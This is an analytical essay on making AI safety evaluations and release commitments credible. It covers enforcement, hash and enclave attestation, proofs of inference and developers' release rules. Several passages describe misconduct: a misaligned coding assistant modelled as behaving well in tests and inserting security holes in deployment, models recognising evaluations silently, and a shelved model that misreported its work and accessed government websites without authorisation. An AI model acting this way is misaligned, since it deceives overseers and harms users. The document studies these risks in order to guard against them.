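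The other dispute was about the government's power to block a dangerous model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

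Hashim adds that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm that could come from leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than it is now, partly because it would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

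Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. Hashim says "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company. A government that can block any model at will might use this power against companies it dislikes, even if their models pass every test. Developers would then have less reason to care about the tests. A court that required evidence could tie the penalty more closely to what evaluators found.

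But the draft weakens this link by letting the court disregard the evaluators' findings. The government would have to make its own case from the beginning, while the model might already be in use. A compromise would be to let a serious finding by a qualified evaluator pause a release for a short, fixed period. The developer could ask a court to lift the pause during that time, and would have a strong interest in a quick hearing.

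An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. As written, the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it unchanged, Illinois could lose its compulsory audits and have evaluators who need no licence. Hashim reports that the FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws but replace them with stricter federal rules.

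In September 2026, a draft Senate bill included a legal duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block unsafe models, and another attempt to override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Will regulators carry out their threats?

A regulator's threat to enforce a rule can be empty for the same reason that Alice's promise to test can be. Once a developer has broken the rule, enforcing it means years of work, an angry company and perhaps an angry foreign government, so the regulator may choose not to. Myerson's question about what commits officials to do their part applies to every law in the table above.

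Christoph says that the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small and that even fewer outside experts could test such models. A report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even that might not be enough. Stein and colleagues estimated that each threat would require up to a dozen auditors, so examining six developers for three threats at the same time would take up to 216 people.

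The AI Office has tried to make up for this by hiring help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance with safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. Contractors can add skilled staff quickly, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or depend on them for access.

The office started well by writing to more than 30 companies at once, which made its requests look routine and gave developers little reason to take offence. An evaluation is more like a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it singles out one company. The Act also sets no schedule for evaluations, so nobody can say that one is overdue.

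The Commission sounds willing to enforce the Act. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its record with large online platforms is more mixed. It opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, a law on online content. Christoph thinks that early cases like this made other platforms take the law more seriously. But the first fine, €120 million for X, came two years later, in December 2025. A developer would probably replace the model under investigation several times during a case that long.

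Enforcement can also provoke political retaliation. Later that month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the Commission may expect a similar reaction if it withdraws one of their models.

In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, so enforcement depends on one elected official, who might be too busy to act or might not want to upset a large local employer. Allowing customers or evaluators to sue would reduce that dependence, but it would also lead to weak lawsuits and give companies another reason to write vague promises.

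The FTC seems eager at the moment. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's AI task force and has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems. But the agency took up the issue after a summer of widely reported incidents, and its interest could fade when press coverage does or a new chair takes over. Its closeness to the White House is also a problem, because a fine encourages a company to keep its promises only if breaking them makes the fine more likely. If developers come to believe that fines depend mostly on how well they get on with the president, they may conclude that their money is better spent on lobbying than on testing.

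## Proving that the promised test was run on the real system

A fine or a lost deposit can punish a broken promise only if somebody can show that the developer broke it. Outsiders will usually notice if a test never takes place, but they may not notice if customers get a different system from the one the evaluator tested. Alice gets nothing for her $7,000 if Bobble can give her programmer an honest assistant and then install a thieving one.

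### The wrong model and the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, whose weights anyone can download. An "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, took second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was different from the one it released for download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

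Companies could also test models privately on the leaderboard. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private variants and then published the top scorer. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Volkswagen cheated differently, by fitting its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched to a cleaner mode until the test was over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving, and the company admitted the deception in 2015.

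*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples. Some smartphones run faster when they detect a popular speed test. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them several months after a software update.

Voters on the leaderboard judged a different model from the one people could download. Outsiders can catch this kind of cheating by checking that the tested model and the released one are identical. It is harder to catch the kind the emissions inspectors faced, in which they had the right car but it behaved differently when they tested it.

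Alice must also commit to the identity check. Even if she tests every assistant, Bobble will gain by swapping it afterwards unless she compares the installed copy with the tested one more than 5/6 of the time, the same threshold as for the tests themselves. Her promise to compare them is easy to believe because comparing two files takes almost no effort.

### From a hash to a signed result

The comparison relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one number in a model's weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash to identify a model without revealing its weights.

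*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that uses hashes to link a test to the model that customers use. In the running example, it would work as follows.

Bobble first publishes the hash of its assistant's weights. If it later substitutes another model, the hashes won't match. The hash alone doesn't show whether the model is any good or whether customers will get it. The same weights can also behave very differently with other instructions or without a safety filter, so Bobble should publish hashes of the instructions and the filter too.

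The evaluator then publishes a hash of its test questions and of the program that scores the answers. After that, it can't drop a question because Bobble did badly on it. It can keep the questions secret until it retires the test, and then publish them so that outsiders can check them against the hash and judge the questions. Until then, outsiders have to trust that the evaluator wrote a sensible test and didn't show it to Bobble. A public draw like the one Alice used to decide when to test could also choose the questions from a larger set.

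The test runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. Before sending anything, Bobble and the evaluator each check a signed hash of the enclave's software against the version they agreed to use. They then send the model and the test, encrypted so that only that enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. Both sides still have to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves.

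After the test, the chip signs an attestation, a statement that a particular test gave a particular result on a particular model. The chip signs with a secret key that its maker built in, and anyone can check the signature against the maker's public certificates. The enclave posts the attestation to a public log, so neither Bobble nor the evaluator can change the score.

Bobble might still test several versions and advertise only the best result, as the developer on the leaderboard did. The log should therefore record every test when it starts as well as when it finishes. Trask and colleagues point out that whoever hosts an enclave can turn it off, and a start entry with no matching finish would also reveal a test cancelled this way.

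Finally, customers need to know that they are using the tested model. In the protocol, customers' requests also go to an enclave. The enclave gets the attestation from the log, compares the hash in it with that of the model Bobble has loaded, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with its own attestation, which Alice could later show to a regulator. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working service whose software does a similar check, comparing the weights and settings with fixed hashes before it lets the model start.

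This kind of check would have revealed that the two versions of Maverick differed, but it would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

A strict check also fails after every update, however small, so a developer that changes its model each week would need a new test each week or a rule about which changes are minor. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave certify that it made a compressed copy from a particular original, but compression can change how a model behaves. In their trial, a compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. They attribute part of the gap to compression.

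Few customers can check their answers like this today. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a list of the versions of a model, its software and its instructions that an enclave may run. But *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none offered this protection through the interface that ordinary programmers use.

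Without attested answers, an evaluator has to inspect the deployed copies from time to time, and it shouldn't say when. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* simulated a company that knew in advance which 4 of its 12 reports an auditor would check. The company reported honestly in those four and exaggerated in the other eight, so the auditor found no discrepancy. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them private, it found discrepancies.

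### Secrets on both sides

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret from developers, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. Developers can train a model on test questions by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

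An evaluator that tests a model through its ordinary interface sends every question to the developer. An access agreement can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator can't see whether the developer complies. An enclave lets each side keep its secrets from the other. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could each send a figure to an enclave running a program they have both read, and the program would output only which figure is larger.

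An AI test is more difficult because the programs themselves may contain secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out part of its program. The hidden part can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side can also provide a dummy version of its model or test so that the other can check that the model and test work together.

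They tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The test questions, which no model had seen before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, judged the answers. An earlier trial in 2024, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, had used only five test questions and GPT-2, a model from 2019. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time it takes to agree on contracts and review code, rather than the computing cost.

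The trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Enclaves protect their users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. Google built the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code, because replacing Google's private software would have taken too much work. Many of the coauthors work for Google, and they disclose these limits. A sceptical customer would probably want the next test to run on another company's cloud.

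The machine's location also matters because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclave makers have tended to give up protection against physical attacks to keep overhead low. This is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer in a well-guarded building, but less reassuring for an evaluator whose test runs in the developer's own data centre, where the developer's staff can open the machine.

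If the test were run on chips from several makers, an attacker would have to break each maker's chips to fake every result. But as Schnabl and colleagues note, the secrets would be less safe, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

### What hardware and mathematical proofs cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their protocol in 2025 on ordinary processors, using a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. They expected enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

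The newest chips do much better than that. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight. Badly chosen settings could slow a model by 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

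Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, the developer supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that this would also protect customers if someone other than the developer, such as a reseller, quietly substituted a cheaper model.

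These proofs take far more computation than the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a lighter method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but checking one path provides weaker evidence than proving the whole calculation.

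Full proofs have improved quickly too. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Anthropic's FlashProve works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

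| Method | Model size | Measured cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors, 2025 | 8 billion | 48 times the price of an unprotected graphics chip | Yes |
| Enclave on graphics chips, 2026 | 229 billion | 1.5 to 3% slower | Yes |
| Full proof by Solberg's method, 2026 | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time | No |
| Full proof with FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, 16 billion in use | 70 to 95 times the overhead | Yes |

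Solberg's proofs gradually reveal the weights, and about 20,000 of them could leak a closed model, so they suit models that anyone can download. FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. The largest frontier models have more than a trillion parameters and need many machines, and none of these measurements covers a model that large.

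Cryptographic proofs can also require substituting a slightly different model for the original. Graphics chips give slightly different results from one run to the next, so a proof needs a version of the model rebuilt in whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's main example, the rebuilt model's first choice of token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. A proof about the rebuilt model doesn't apply to the original, so the evaluator would have to test the rebuilt version and the developer would have to offer it to customers.

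Even an overhead of 50 times may be affordable for a single test. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 would cost $64. But a developer that spends $100 million a year answering customers would have to spend more than $4 billion to prove every answer.

The developer could instead prove one answer in a thousand, which would add about 5% to its costs. It would have to commit to all its answers before a public draw chose which ones to prove. If it had used the wrong model for 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing this (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

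At current prices, enclaves are the practical choice for most tests of large models. A cryptographic proof is more attractive when the two sides can't agree on a chip maker or cloud company to trust, as might happen between rival governments.

### Detecting a swap through the interface

A customer often has only the model's answers as evidence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that tests of a model's behaviour can reveal faults but can't confirm that a company is serving the expected version. They can, however, provide statistical evidence that the company has swapped in a different one.

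Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question half the time. An evaluator asks the deployed model the same question 400 times and gets "yes" 60% of the time. Chance alone would typically move the figure by about 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points is strong evidence that something has changed. If the difference were only one point, the evaluator would need 40,000 requests for equally strong evidence.

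Finding no difference is less conclusive than finding one. Bobble could supply an assistant that behaves exactly like the tested one until an account holds more than $90,000. It could also send requests from known evaluators to the tested model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. An evaluator should therefore use ordinary accounts and ask the kind of questions customers ask.

Some methods also examine the calculation behind an answer. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes between checks on a model's internal values and checks on how it chose each word. TOPLOC, a system of the first kind, records a compact fingerprint of the internal values, as Solberg explains. A verifier with a copy of the model repeats the calculation and checks whether the fingerprints roughly match. The small differences between runs prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to decide how much variation to allow. If it allows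 too much, a slightly altered model could pass.

TOPLOC takes little compute compared with a full proof, but it requires a copy of the weights, which most evaluators of closed models don't have. With another method, SVIP, the company returns some of the model's internal values with each answer. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, SVIP covers only the case in which a company substitutes a cheaper model.

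### Models that recognise a test

Even when all these checks succeed and everyone agrees that the tested model is the one on sale, the model might behave differently during testing, as Volkswagen's cars did. With AI, this could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that wants to know whether its AI coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, in this case putting security holes in customers' programs. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no security holes. Customers then use the assistant 10,000 times.

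A simple calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks. The chance that it passes every test is then

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

An aligned assistant always passes, so after 1,000 clean results the odds that the assistant is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000.

The calculation is wrong if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use. It behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests and then puts a security hole in all 10,000 programs. Since it is just as likely to pass as an aligned assistant, the chance that the assistant is misaligned stays at 50%, no matter how many tests it passes.

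Now suppose the assistant plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use. It has to choose one probability of misbehaving, *p*, for both. If it gains 1 from each security hole that reaches a customer and nothing otherwise, it will choose *p* to maximise

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × *p*.

The best choice for a misaligned assistant is 1/1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it produces about 10 security holes. Out of 100 aligned and 100 misaligned assistants, all the aligned ones and about 37 of the misaligned ones would pass, so an assistant that passes has a 37/137, or about 27%, chance of being misaligned.

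More tests would help here. With 2,000 tests, the assistant would halve its rate of misbehaviour, so customers would get about five security holes instead of 10. The company would be no more likely to catch the assistant, which would again have about a 37% chance of passing.

In practice, an AI assistant might recognise real use only occasionally, for example when it sees a detail that no evaluator could have invented. Suppose this happens in 5% of customers' tasks and never in a test. The assistant does best by behaving well until it sees such a detail, which lets it pass every test and then misbehave about 500 times. In this version of the model, waiting is the best strategy if more than about one real task in a thousand contains such a detail, and adding tests makes waiting more attractive.

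| A misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Security holes in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Plans ahead, can't recognise tests or real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises 5% of real tasks | 100% | 50% | 500 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking the numbers too literally, because the 50% starting point is arbitrary and an evaluator might miss subtle damage that the calculation assumes they would catch. Still, the example shows that the value of 1,000 clean tests depends heavily on an assumption about the model that the tests can't confirm.

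There is growing evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. The institute's full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

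A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. An evaluator that relied on the model's written reasoning would miss most of these cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test of Claude 3.7 in which the documents said that a high score in biology would prevent its release. The model noticed that this was a test and considered giving wrong answers on purpose, but it submitted the correct ones. The 96% figure also includes any run in which Mythos 5.2 only considered the possibility that it was being tested.

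Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during a set of automated tests and found signs in 43% of them that awareness of the test affected the model's choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Customers need to know this to decide how far to rely on the results.

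Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from the kind of work customers give it. A developer can also limit what customers may use the model for, so that real tasks look more like the tests. Hashes and attestations would help with unannounced tests, because an evaluator could hide the tests among ordinary requests and still confirm that the right model had answered. But a more capable model may be better at spotting small differences between a test and real work.

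An assistant that passed would get the same attestation in every row of the table above, one that correctly identifies the model and the test and reports 1,000 clean results. With only proof that the test took place, a customer can't tell whether the chance of misalignment is one in 20,000 or one in two, because that depends on whether the assistant knew it was a test.

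## Committing to act on the result

A developer can prove that an evaluator tested the right model and still release that model after it fails. If Bobble expects Alice to hire it whatever her test finds, it earns 25 from an honest assistant and 150 from a thieving one, so it steals. Alice's $7,000 then buys her only advance notice of the theft.

Deterrence weakens if Bobble thinks Alice might ignore a bad result. Ignoring some failed tests weakens it just as much as using a test that misses some thefts. Even if Alice tests every time, she has to act on more than five in six bad results to deter Bobble.

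In the original example, Alice would always act on the result, because hiring a thief costs her 100 and declining costs nothing. But suppose that by the time the result arrives, she has closed her old investment account and signed contracts that depend on the assistant, so backing out would cost her 120. She now loses less by hiring the thief, and would need a commitment power of 20 to refuse. Bobble foresees this and steals. Alice then has no reason to buy the test, since no result would change her decision.

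### Spent money and rivals' releases

A developer that tests its own finished model is in a similar position. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and would then earn $800 million. Cancelling it before training starts gives up a profit of $300 million. After training, the $500 million cannot be recovered, so withholding the model gives up the full $800 million.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Testing this early is a good idea because the developer can still save part of the training budget by stopping.

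Competition makes it more tempting to release a model that has failed a test. Suppose two developers each have such a model, and each needs a month to fix it. Waiting costs a developer $50 million if its rival also waits, but $200 million if the rival releases and takes its customers. Releasing the faulty model costs $100 million in expected lawsuits and lost trust.

Each developer will wait if it expects the other to wait, and release if it expects the other to release. A promise to wait whatever the rival does therefore needs a commitment power of 100, while a promise to wait as long as the rival waits needs no commitment power. The second promise works only if each developer can see what the other is doing, and it gets weaker as the number of rivals grows. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all five will wait is only 59%.

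### Binding only half of the promise

Alice might be able to bind herself to test but not to act on the result, or the other way round. To bind her actions, she could instruct her bank to release her savings only when it receives a signed report of a clean test. She could still skip the test, but that would save her 7 and lose her the whole deal. She therefore tests every time without having promised to, and Bobble can never gain by stealing.

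The table shows what she earns on average. A binding test rate means just over 5/6, as before.

| Alice can bind herself to | Backing out is free | Backing out costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.25 | −100 |
| A test rate | 19.17 | −105.83 |
| No deal without a clean test | 18 | 18 |
| A test rate, and no deal after a failed test | 19.17 | 19.17 |

An employer who can back out of a hire for free only needs a binding promise about how often she will test. If backing out is expensive, the same promise leaves her worse off than no promise, because she pays for the tests and still hires a candidate they show to be a thief.

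*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies the same question for a regulator that limits a factory's pollution. Only the factory knows how clean its technology is, and it can close or move away if the limit is too strict. An inspection is expensive but reveals the truth. A regulator that can fully bind itself in advance inspects some factories at random, and rewards those that told the truth with a looser limit than it would choose after the inspection if it were not bound.

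If the regulator can bind itself only to pollution limits, it loses the benefit of random inspections but does as well as it could with any predictable inspections. It announces that if it doesn't inspect, it will set a limit so strict that the factory would leave. The regulator then gains nothing by skipping the inspection, much as Alice gains nothing by skipping the test once her bank has its instructions.

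If the regulator can bind itself only to inspections, it never does better than this and sometimes does worse, because it has to inspect some dirty factories it would rather have rejected without inspection. Ahmadzadeh finds that in some cases, promising to inspect any factory that asks is enough to match the best predictable policy. An AI regulator might similarly achieve more with a rule that no model goes on sale without a signed report than with a promise to test every model.

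### A limit with an audited exception

A developer writes its release rule before it knows what its next model will be like, so a strict rule will sometimes block a release that would do more good than harm. But if the developer can waive the rule whenever it likes, the rule won't stop any release the developer wants to make.

*Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) analyses a compromise between strict limits and full discretion. For example, a manager knows better than head office how much a project needs, but always wants to spend more. Head office lets the manager spend freely up to a limit. A manager who finds the limit too tight can ask for an audit and then spend the amount it shows to be right.

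Halac and Yared prove that this rule is the best one if audits are cheap enough. If audits are more expensive, head office may prefer to audit only medium-sized requests, but it would then have to commit to decisions that look wrong after the audit. If it can't, the limit with an audited exception is always best. An earlier version, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, cites company budgets and government spending rules as examples of such limits. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar structure in world trade rules. A government can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but has to prove special circumstances to go above it.

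A hypothetical example shows when flexibility is worth having for AI. Suppose ten models exceed a limit on dangerous abilities. Each would bring $100 million in benefits. Eight have good enough safeguards, but the other two would each cause $1 billion of harm.

| Rule | Models released | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | All ten | −$1 billion |
| Fixed ban above the limit | None | 0 |
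| Exception after a perfect $5 million audit | The eight safe ones | $750 million |

The audited exception is far better here, but its advantage depends on the audit's accuracy. If auditors wrongly passed more than about 42% of the dangerous models, the fixed ban would be better. If each dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, that threshold would be below 4%. For the worst risks, a fixed rule may therefore be safer until evaluators know how often their tests miss a dangerous model.

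### Release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published release rules, which are fixed in advance and tie deployment to evaluation results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

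| | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Anthropic, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at a threshold | No release of a "High" model without sufficient safeguards; for a "Critical" one, no further development either | Anthropic weighs the risks and benefits in a published report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
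| Who else has a say | The board may reverse a decision | The board and a separate trust must approve some reports |
| Who changes the text | Company leadership, after advice from an internal group | The board, after consulting the trust |

OpenAI's leaders have a lot of control over the rule that restrains them, though the rule looks stricter. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model. The leaders appoint the group's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster".

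In 2025 OpenAI also left its most important safeguards, those for a Critical model, unspecified. Its framework required it to halt development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to revise the framework before then. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later and called for stronger safeguards, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra the same month. Under a rule like this, a company sets the threshold in advance but may choose the safeguards when a valuable model is nearly ready.

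Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and its own list of changes includes these:

- In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also allowed six months instead of three between full assessments, because the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.
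- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before its models reached the current one.
- In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and gave up the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did.
- In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
- In July 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress was steady or slowing.

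Each change has a plausible reason, and the April change strengthened outside control. But a customer who relied on the 2023 text could not have known which rule would apply in 2026.

Anthropic explains the February 2026 change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

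Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers this to keeping the promise on paper and quietly breaking it later, or changing the policy just before a release.

Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to keep it. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In effect, it concluded that its commitment was not strong enough to make it pause alone, given what it would lose by doing so. Outsiders can now predict more accurately what the company will do, but they have less protection.

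A notice period would make it harder for developers to rewrite such rules when convenient. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could in principle change the rule and release a model on the same day. If every weakening took effect only after six months, and a developer released a new model every two months, the change would come too late to help a model that had just failed.

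The developer could also put the rule in a document that a government can enforce. Both companies publish separate documents to comply with laws such as California's. OpenAI (2026) says that its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. A developer risks less by breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Both companies adjust their rules to what competitors do, but in opposite directions. OpenAI starts from a strict rule but may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released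 a similar one.

Anthropic's rule is flexible by default but stricter in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. When a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to catch up.

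These clauses have different effects when little is known about rivals. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless there is proof that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic is free to go ahead if there is no proof that its rivals are cautious. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race with a careless competitor, although the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

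If every developer had OpenAI's clause and followed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, so the clause is less likely to start a race to the bottom than it may seem. A developer without such a rule could still start one, because the others could then lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the promise to wait as long as the rival waits. It requires little commitment power but a lot of information, some of which outside evaluators could supply. A credible test of one developer could therefore make it easier for another to keep its promise.

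OpenAI has also moved towards a joint approach. In November 2026, it proposed that developers agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing them, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it.

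### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a bad test result did stop a release. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it after its researchers raised concerns. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

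OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. In late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger defences the company was using to resume training.

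The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up some revenue because of a test, but probably not much. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. Customers therefore already had a new model, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in an extra $50 million a month for two months, for example, OpenAI gave up $100 million.

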